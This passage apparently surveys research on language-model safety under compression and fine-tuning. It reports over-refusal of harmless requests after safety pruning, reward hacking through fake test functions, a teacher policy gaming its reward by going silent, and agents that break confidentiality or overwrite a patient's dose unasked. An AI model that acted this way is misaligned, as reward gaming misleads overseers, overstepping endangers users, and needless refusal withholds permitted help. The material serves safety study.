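The pattern of rounding errors depends on details unrelated to safety. For example, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.30 if the permitted values are multiples of 0.10, and 0.36 if they are multiples of 0.12, so the error changes sign. Kaya found that behaviour also differed among 4-bit methods. AWQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounded values, reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M, a common format for running models on laptops, shifted neither model.

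Half of the rounding error was enough to lower Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, but it hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. An engineer who checked only text prediction would probably have missed the change.

### Larger audits

Many engineers check quality first and test safety only if something looks wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and storage format, built from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It compared 36 pairs of answer-quality and safety measures. In every pair, better quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others.

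In nine of the 51 combinations, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. It fell most in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, another method that relies on sample text. By contrast, Q4_K_M never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, which fits Kaya's result for that format.

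The two researchers' results for GPTQ conflict. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refused harmful requests less often, by 20.9 percentage points, whereas Kaya's complied with them less often, by 5.2 points. The two researchers used different requests and different copies of the model. If the effect depends on the particular rounding error, two copies of one model can differ in this way even when they are quantized with the same method and bit width.

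A broader comparison also found no link between skill and safety. In *UNICOMP*, Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compressed two main models by quantization, pruning and distillation, for 17 combinations in all. The share of general performance that a compressed model kept had a rank correlation of −0.04 with the share of its safety score that it kept. But the correlations with truthfulness, robustness and ethics were between 0.73 and 0.90.

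At least one larger model kept its refusals under far heavier compression. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at between 16 and about 1.1 bits per weight. The quantized versions all refused about 98% of harmful requests and about a third of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Even the smallest version was neither more nor less cautious by these measures, though it scored 87.7% on a knowledge test, compared with 95.2% for the original. The quantized versions volunteered stereotypes in about a quarter of open-ended answers, which the refusal tests could not detect, but an independent judge found little change in that rate as the number of bits fell.

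### Decision margins

Some refusals may survive quantization while others don't because their decision margins differ. A decision margin is the gap between the score of the option a model chooses and the score of the next-highest option. Quantization changes these scores, and the decision flips if the chosen option's score falls relative to the other's by more than the margin.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned this into a formula. Suppose the disturbance follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. A decision with margin $m$ then flips with probability

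$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A margin of $0.5\sigma$ gives a 31% chance of a flip, a margin of $2\sigma$ gives 2.3%, and a margin of $3\sigma$ gives 0.13%.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests. It refuses 800 by a margin of $3\sigma$ and 100 by $0.5\sigma$, and it complies with the other 100 by $0.5\sigma$. Quantization flips about one of the firm refusals, 31 of the narrow refusals and 31 of the narrow compliances. This changes the model's response to 63 requests but lowers its refusal rate only from 90.0% to 89.9%. Kaya's 8-bit copies behaved much like this.

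The refusal rate can change for two reasons. One is that the disturbance is biased in one direction. If it is centred on $0.5\sigma$ in favour of refusing, about 16 of the narrow refusals become compliances and 50 of the narrow compliances become refusals, so the refusal rate rises to 93.4%.

The other is an imbalance in the narrow decisions. Suppose the model narrowly refuses 150 requests and narrowly complies with 50, with the 800 firm refusals as before. A disturbance with no preferred direction now flips 46 narrow refusals but only 15 narrow compliances, so the refusal rate falls from 95.0% to 91.9%. On harmless requests, where most narrow decisions are probably compliances, the same disturbance would add refusals. Random error therefore tends to make a well-trained model worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than more cautious overall.

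### Evidence for and against the margin account

Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on reward models, which score answers so that a system can pick the better one. In all 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$. Quantizing one 1-billion-parameter model flipped 119 of its 2,985 decisions. Of these, 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so its accuracy hardly changed.

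Larger models in the same family had fewer narrow margins. About 25% of the smallest model's decisions had margins within $2\sigma$, compared with 7% for the model with 8 billion parameters. This may help explain why Ferrara's much larger model kept its refusals, though Ferrara did not measure margins.

Work on other kinds of model points the same way:

- *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that questions on which one original model was less than 70% confident made up 16% of the test but between 86% and 100% of the flips, depending on the format.
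- *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) covers language models that fill in several words at once. Among their narrowest choices, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in another, which is close to a coin toss.
- Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a small model that chooses between named options. Its 4-bit version changed 4.3% of decisions on familiar kinds of question and 21.4% on unfamiliar ones. Only 4% of the familiar questions had a narrow margin, compared with 59% of the unfamiliar ones.

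The last result matters for safety because a compressed model can look almost unchanged on an ordinary test set and still often choose differently from the original in unfamiliar situations.

The formula predicts the number of flipped decisions less accurately. It overestimated the total for every reward model. For judges that give their verdicts in words, it sometimes greatly underestimated the total. In one case it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did. A few confident decisions also flip. One 4-bit copy in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* changed 11 of the 18,125 answers on which the original was at least 90% confident.

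Researchers also disagree about what quantization does to the margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed in 2026 that it shrinks them towards zero. Khan and Tiwari found that rounding shifted them all by roughly the same amount and added noise. A straight-line model of the margins predicts flips poorly when engineers delete whole layers. After Khan and Tiwari removed four layers, it predicted that 7.6% of decisions would flip, but only 0.4% did.

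There is less evidence on refusal itself. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) treats refusal as a margin that noise can cross, but it concerns rounding a model's working memory of the conversation, not its weights. Kaya cites a workshop paper by Razan and Shivam in which the weakest refusals were the ones that broke, although more broke than random noise would predict.

Margins can therefore help an engineer find the refusals at risk, but they don't show whether the overall rate will rise or fall. Llama originally complied with 45% of Kaya's adversarially worded requests. Because that rate is so close to half, random flips would probably have mostly cancelled out, so the 10-point fall needed a bias toward refusal. The reversed error suggests that the particular rounding caused this bias.

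### Pruning and the loss of refusal

Heavy pruning can destroy a model's ability to write sensible replies. To account for this, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, sorted a pruned model's replies to harmful requests into coherent refusals, incoherent text and coherent compliance. The model was LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about images, and they pruned it by removing the weights that contributed least to its internal signals. The last column of the table is derived from the others.

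| Version | Refused | Incoherent | Complied | Refused, among coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| 10% of weights removed | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| 20% removed | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| 30% removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| 50% removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

Refusals declined slowly until 30% of the weights were gone, then dropped by almost a third between 30% and 50%. Harmful compliance also fell over that range, to below its original level. At 50%, a fifth of the model's replies made no sense, and its coherent replies were refusals less often than those of any other version. Harmful output fell because the model could do less of anything, which is the equivalent of underfitting in a compressed model. A test that counted only harmful replies would have rated this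 version the safest.

The researchers also looked for the parts of the model responsible for refusal. After they pruned the 30 components that seemed most important to it, the model gave coherent refusals 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% after they pruned 30 random components. Refusal in this model was apparently spread across too many components for pruning a few to remove it.

Other models respond differently to losing half their weights. In von Rad and colleagues' tests with the same pruning method, Llama's reasoning score fell to 40% of its original value, while its safety score was 101% of the original. Qwen's reasoning score fell to 79% and its safety score to 77%. The safety score combines refusing misuse, resisting adversarial prompts and avoiding over-refusal, so it can stay stable while each of these changes. Llama's result also doesn't show that pruning preserved its judgement,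 since a model that reasons so badly may fail to produce a usable harmful answer.

### Removing selected weights

Pruning can reduce harmful output much more efficiently if researchers choose the weights for that purpose. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful and to ordinary replies, then deleted weights that mattered only for the harmful ones. Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful output in several adversarial tests.

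The pruned models kept most of their general skill, with the largest loss in following instructions. They also became more cautious and tended to refuse harmless questions, such as those about personal finance. These refusals don't fully explain the drop in harmful output, which occurred even when the researchers had disabled the models' ability to refuse. Deleting random weights of similar size did not reproduce the effect, so the caution came from which weights were removed rather than how many.

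In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) chose which weights to prune using a method that needs less compute, and measured its drawbacks. The method compares how active each weight is during unsafe and safe replies, then prunes one part of the model at a time until about 3% of the parameters are gone. They also tried removing 3% in a single uniform pass. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B.

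| Version | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% removed uniformly | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| 3% removed step by step | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The uniform pass halved the unsafe replies but ruined the model. The careful method nearly eliminated them and kept most of the model's usefulness, but the model refused almost half of the harmless requests. For a related model with about three times as many parameters, the careful method lowered unsafe replies from 15.8% to 3.8% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 16.3% to 24.3%.

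This kind of pruning can make a model reliably more restrained, but it depends on examples of harmful and harmless behaviour, much as safety training does. Pruning to save memory selects weights by a different rule, so there is no reason to expect the same result.

### Compressed agents that invent steps

Refusal tests are a weak measure of caution in a model that operates software or equipment, because a cautious agent should also do no more than its instructions require. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (July 2026), Kennedy and Kennedy gave compressed models a written procedure with ten ordered steps and one conditional step, along with a second procedure in the same prompt as a distraction. The models had to list the steps that applied, and the researchers counted any listed step that didn't belong to the right procedure.

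They compared pruning with low-rank truncation, which breaks each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

and drops the patterns with the smallest strengths $\sigma_i$. Engineers commonly accept a compressed model if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, is no more than 1.15 times the original's.

| Model and method | Perplexity relative to original | Extra invented steps per query |
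|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, light truncation | 1.069 | +1.73 |
| Mistral-7B, heavier truncation | 1.201 | +2.93 |
| Mistral-7B, pruning | 1.176 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, light truncation | 1.089 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, heavier truncation | 1.290 | +1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruning | 1.289 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, truncation | 1.17 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 |

The lightly truncated Mistral passed the perplexity check comfortably but added almost two wrong steps to each list. The pruned Mistral predicted text less well but added none. It also had about twice as much total error in its weights, so the amount of damage can't explain the difference. Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the difference to the structure of the error: truncation removes whole patterns, while pruning leaves scattered gaps. Quantization also produced a few invented steps, but only when they compressed the model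 much more heavily.

Mistral is the only clear case of a model that passed the perplexity check and then failed the test. Llama invented steps only after its perplexity had risen far beyond the limit, so it would have failed the check. Kennedy and Kennedy count Qwen as a pass, but its ratio of 1.17 is slightly above their limit. The count also includes steps copied from the distracting procedure, so some of the errors may be confusion between the two texts rather than invention. The models only listed steps. In real use, an agent might carry out an extra step, such as restarting a server, or a person might notice the mistake first.

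Kennedy and Kennedy propose screening compressed models by the total size of the weight error and how much of it lies in a few strong patterns. The screen correctly sorted six versions of Mistral and Llama, but the researchers had set its thresholds using those same six, so it still needs to be tested on other models.

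## Fine-tuning penalties that favour small changes

When developers train a language model further with reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for departing from the policy it started with. A model that stays close to a trusted starting policy is simple and conservative by definition, so the open question is whether it also avoids harm.

### The objective and its solution

The model receives a prompt $x$ and writes a reply $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ comes from a learned reward model, a program that checks answers, or another language model acting as a judge. The usual objective is

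$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Here $\beta$ is the price of divergence, so a larger $\beta$ means a stricter penalty, which is the reverse of its role in the information-cost formula above. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

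The best policy is the starting policy reweighted by exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose one reply in 10,000 from the starting model contains a trick that fools the grader. Replies with the trick get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.5. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the trick's odds grow by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, and it appears in 1.5% of replies. Halving the penalty to $\beta = 0.05$ raises the factor to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and the trick appears in 69% of replies.

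A model that switches entirely to a behaviour with starting probability $p$ has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the starting model. If the trick has a starting probability of about 1 in 10,000, using it every time takes only 9.2 nats. A reply with a starting probability of zero stays impossible, but language models give almost every reply some probability.

The formula, which describes the ideal solution, also leaves the odds between equally rewarded replies unchanged, so a model should keep its original mix of right answers and wrongly accepted ones. Real training can produce a different mix. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a network of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication questions, a setup small enough to compute the probability of every answer. Their checker accepted one wrong answer to each question. Before training, wrong answers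 made up about 13% of the total probability of accepted answers. When each question had a different wrong answer, training by ordinary gradient steps cut that share to 2.5%. When all the questions had the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16%, with wide variation between runs, and a higher learning rate raised it by 60 percentage points. The questions share the network's weights, so training on a question where the checker accepts an answer makes that answer more likely on every question, and training on one where the checker rejects it makes it less likely.

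### What the penalty prevents in practice

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader ran a test function that the model could write, so an empty function earned full marks. The table shows results under the system prompt used in training.

| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
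|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the hacking but also much of the improvement. The method in the last row trained the model under a prompt about programming, but penalised only changes in its behaviour without that prompt. Hacking nearly disappeared in both settings. Accuracy varied by about 2 to 6 points between runs, so the evidence on hacking is much stronger than that on accuracy.

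The penalty can also keep training from breaking down. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a large training run without the penalty lost nearly all the randomness in its outputs and its reward crashed, while the reward rose steadily with the penalty.

A penalty doesn't always stop reward hacking, however. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a weak judge's scores. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar hacking at every weight. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues' starting model very rarely wrote fake test functions, so that exploit required a lot of divergence. Getting high scores from a weak judge may require only a shift towards phrases that the model already uses often.

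*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last resort, because it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but does not correct the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) add in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty slows training, and that some developers have dropped it for rule-based rewards. They propose favouring solutions where a small change in the weights barely changes the reward, on the theory that exploits tend to be solutions where such a change lowers the reward sharply. This approach outperformed the KL penalty in their experiments.

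### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies answers from an outside source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, using no KL penalty with either method. At equal skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

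This happens because these models learn from their own outputs. Training can only strengthen replies the model already produces, so it tends to find the nearest policy that succeeds. In a smaller experiment, a network had to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network starts with 50% on "4", 10% on "8" and 40% on odd digits. The nearest perfect policy raises "4" to 83% and "8" to 17%, a divergence of 0.5 nats from the starting policy. If a teacher instead labels every even picture "8", matching those labels requires a divergence of 2.3 nats.

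In that experiment, KL divergence from the starting network on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, divergence explained 71%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which supports the view that divergence matters more than the training method.

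*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) likewise assumes that models stay near their starting policy even without an explicit penalty, partly because developers rarely train them to convergence.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning preserves skills, but weaker evidence that it is safe. A bias towards the nearest high-reward policy helps only if that policy is harmless. Zhao and colleagues' model also learned from its own outputs, and without a penalty it cheated on half the problems.

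### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

The starting policy is usually built on a model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to a prediction of what trustworthy people would do gives much less protection than staying close to what they would actually do.

Their argument begins with the fact that a new policy can match a model of a trusted person and still diverge from that person. Suppose a trusted clerk never deletes customer records, but a model of the clerk, trained on limited data, gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. A new policy that matches the model also deletes records one time in a thousand, so it has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the clerk. This can happen because training the model on the clerk's behaviour makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{clerk}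 \,\|\, \text{model})$ small, which does not limit $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new policy} \,\|\, \text{clerk})$.

More data may not close the gap. To show why, Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the clerk and gives each one a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits. For any program that fits the clerk's record, another program behaves identically until some event happens for the first time and then pursues as much reward as possible. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so past data cannot favour either. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its weight stays at $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.

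An agent can exploit this by waiting for the new event and then switching to maximising reward. The predictor gives that switch a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$, so the total divergence is at most $\Delta$ bits, however long the agent then runs. If the extra instructions take 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions.

Simplicity therefore works against caution here. New behaviour incurs only a small penalty if it has a short description, and "get as much reward as possible" has one. The bound doesn't depend on how careful the clerk was. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

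The danger also depends on the assumptions that near-maximal reward is harmful and that the agent is capable enough to get it. No real model is an ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model.

### The silent teacher

The experiment used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. A fine-tuned policy wrote the teacher's lines, and the original model wrote the student's. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive an automatic classifier rated the reply. The policy also had a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network's design prevented it from exceeding that budget.

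With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget early to establish the pattern. After a few empty lines, the original model also predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, it produced the same pattern of empty replies only part of the time.

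Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations and picked the original teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would contain a teacher this silent. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from real human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model.

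A limit stated per token can make this hard to see, because 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token. When the researchers lengthened the conversation but kept the total budget fixed, empty replies stayed about as common with 10 nats and became more common with 20.

The silent teacher meets several of the definitions of conservative behaviour. It does very little and stays within a tight divergence limit, but it ignores a student who needs help. The experiment supports the claim that a predictor leaves room for simple, unusual behaviour that training can amplify. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising strategies are usually simple, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons.

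### Asking for help when predictions disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more pessimistic predictor instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model of the clerk assigns 70% to replying to a message and 30% to forwarding it, and another assigns 60% and 40%. The pessimistic predictor gives 60% to replying and 30% to forwarding. With the remaining 10% probability, it stops and asks a human.

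If the set includes a correct model of the clerk, the pessimistic probability of any action is never higher than the true one. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{pessimist}) \geq D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{clerk}),$$

so a budget measured against the pessimist also holds against the clerk, and an action that the clerk would never take becomes impossible. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

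Nobody yet knows how to compute this predictor efficiently. An ensemble of models could approximate it, but the guarantee fails if every member makes the same mistake. The agent may also have to ask for help often at first, although Cohen and others proved in earlier work that the chance of asking falls towards zero. Unlike the silent teacher, this agent has a good reason for declining to act, because its models of the trusted person make different predictions.

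### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can also fail because of the reward, even if the starting policy is exactly right. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a reply and $X$ is the error. Whether the penalty works depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

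$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{\lambda t}\, P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

Suppose a reply from the starting model has a $1/t^2$ chance of earning a reward above $t$. A policy can imitate the starting model 99% of the time and give replies with rewards above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. This raises the average reward by about 20, with a divergence of 0.08 nats from the starting model. If the policy instead gives replies with rewards above a million, one time in 100,000, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. By exploiting rarer and more extreme errors in the reward, a policy can gain any amount of reward with arbitrarily little divergence. Its true value hardly improves, because it behaves like the starting model nearly all the time.

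This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, adding about 10 to the average takes roughly 10 nats of divergence, whether the policy uses rewards above 1,000 or above a million. Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting the divergence then limits the gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens, so developers can safely relax the penalty.

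Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have taken 13 nats and added only about 0.02 to the average reward. They consider independence less likely, because a reward model's errors probably depend on the reply's quality. They also note that training might never find the extreme policies their proof describes.

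A reward with an upper limit rules out this failure, because its errors can't grow indefinitely. The problem that Cohen and colleagues described can still occur, since their teacher's reward always lay between 0 and 1.

### Narrow bad advice and broad harm

A small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour, and preferring the smaller weight change can favour the more harmful model. The clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

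In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why models fine-tuned on a narrow task don't learn only that task. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general questions.

Researchers found it difficult to train a model to be harmful only about medicine. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't work. The model was still broadly harmful when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, and with a much smaller share it hardly learned to give bad medical advice. The researchers succeeded by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's answers on other subjects close to the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general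 test questions.

They then compared the narrow and broad solutions for three kinds of small add-on to the model, and in each case the broad solution was easier to reach and keep:

- **Size.** The researchers scaled each add-on up and down and measured the error on the medical training data. The broad solution reached a lower error, usually with smaller weights.
- **Stability.** When they added random noise to the weights, the narrow solution's error rose faster.
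- **Further training.** When they removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training on the same medical data, it became broadly harmful.

A preference for small weights would therefore select the broadly harmful model. The broad rule, "give bad advice", is also shorter than the narrow one, "give bad advice if the question is about medicine".

It's less obvious why the broad solution should fit the medical data better. Commenters on the work suggested that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Suppose it gives the bad training answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of the questions and 0.01 on the rest, while a broad model gives it 0.8 every time. The narrow model's average probability is higher (0.86), but so is its average loss (0.33 compared with 0.22), because the logarithmic loss is very large on the few questions it misses. Another commenter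 objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions. A partial answer is that some cases are unclear, such as a pain in the jaw, and even a little uncertainty raises the loss.

### Small weight changes and small changes in behaviour

The broad solution needed smaller weights but diverged about twice as far from the original model in KL terms, even on medical questions. Which solution counts as the smaller change therefore depends on whether change is measured by weight size or by KL divergence.

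*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of keeping a 7-billion-parameter model close to its starting point. One penalised KL divergence on the training data, and another penalised changes in the model's internal activity. The paper also tested mixing in safe examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much less well than the original model did. The last column shows how well a separate model learned harmless algebra problems in which the operation symbols had swapped meanings.

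| Method | Harmful general answers | Bad medical advice | Swapped-symbol algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on internal changes | 20.2% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| 5% selected safe examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 36.1% |

Keeping the model's internal activity close to the original model's did nothing to prevent broad harm. The KL penalty prevented most of it, but also stopped the model from learning harmless behaviour that differed sharply from its original behaviour. This drawback may be smaller on realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, the penalised model scored 44.6% and the ordinary one 41.6%. The selected examples gave the best overall result because they specified which behaviour to preserve. Each figure comes from a single run.

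The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and others (2026), who found that a little further training without the penalty was enough for the harm to spread.

### Later tests and objections

If training reaches the broad solution only by chance, a different learning-rate schedule might lead to a narrower one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while training a model on risky financial advice. None of the schedules produced a clearly less harmful model with an equal or lower training loss. This fits Turner and colleagues' account, though all the runs may have reached nearly the same solution.

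*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt how broad the broad solution is. It found that harm spread most to questions whose internal representations in the original model were close to those of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Format mattered too, since training data written as code led to harmful answers only about half as often as the same content written as advice.

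The same team compared the internal directions associated with harm in different models. The directions in models trained on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 out of a possible 1. For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more harmful. So there may be several moderately broad solutions, each tied to its training data, instead of one general solution. That would limit Turner and colleagues' explanation without refuting it, since a rule that covers all advice is still simpler than one that covers only medicine.

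Some apparent effects also come from accidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but this largely depended on a difference in the length of the training answers. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models again went through cycles of misalignment and recovery. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for the broad spread as contested.

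## Comparisons of language models of different size

A developer who needs a cheap language model usually picks a small one that is already available instead of compressing a large one. Comparisons between released models can show how small models behave, but they can't isolate the effect of size, because small and large models usually also differ in training data, safety training and release date. Any of these differences could make one model behave more conservatively.

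Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences other than size, but not all, because developers often train the sizes differently. Alibaba, for example, trained most of its smaller Qwen3 models partly by distillation from the larger ones. OpenAI sells several generations of GPT in nano, mini and full-size versions, but does not publish their parameter counts or say exactly how their training differs.

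### Small agents that fail to finish

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes within one family. The study gave each of 21 models a job in a simulated organisation, a set of software tools and a problem to solve. In one scenario, an overwhelmed hospital is waiting for summaries of patient records. The agent can keep processing the records itself, or break confidentiality by sending them to a faster outside service. Every scenario had a safe solution, and none included a request for anything harmful. Another language model judged whether the agent took the harmful action.

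The eight Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The smallest took the harmful action in 16.6% of scenarios, the lowest rate in the family, while most of the larger models exceeded 20%. The next smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, had a rate of 25.6%, the highest of all 21 models tested.

The smallest model's rate was low mostly because the model was weak. Among the runs it completed, the rate was 21.0%, which means it left at least a fifth of its runs unfinished. Chen, Su and colleagues found that, among runs that solved the user's problem, the share with a harmful action was highest at around 1.7 billion parameters, then fell with size and levelled off. They conclude that larger models are relatively safer once success is taken into account.

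That comparison may make small models look worse than they are, because a harmful shortcut can be easier to complete than a careful solution. Suppose two agents each choose the shortcut 20% of the time. The weaker one completes 80% of its shortcuts and 40% of its careful attempts, so a third of its successes are harmful. The stronger one completes 95% of both, so only a fifth of its successes are harmful, although both agents make the same choices. This could partly explain the result, since harmful actions were most common (26.0%) in scenarios that tempted the agent to save effort. A fairer test would use only tasks that every model can finish by either route.

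Other differences mattered about as much as size. GPT-4.1 took the harmful action in 25.75% of scenarios when told to be tolerant of risk, and in 17.0% when told to be averse to it. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between the two smallest Qwen3 models. Claude 4.5 had the lowest rate of any model, at 10.7%, even though it considered the harmful action relatively often.

### Acting before asking

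Many harmful actions begin with a request that leaves something out. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested models on 144 such tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without specifying the new dose. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters tried to submit the change before reading any records. When that failed, it looked up the existing orders, guessed a new dose of 1,500 mg and overwrote the latest order.

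Plaut tested 19 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them, including the smallest, typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Refusing would not always have been safe, since one of the tasks is to send firefighters to a burning building.

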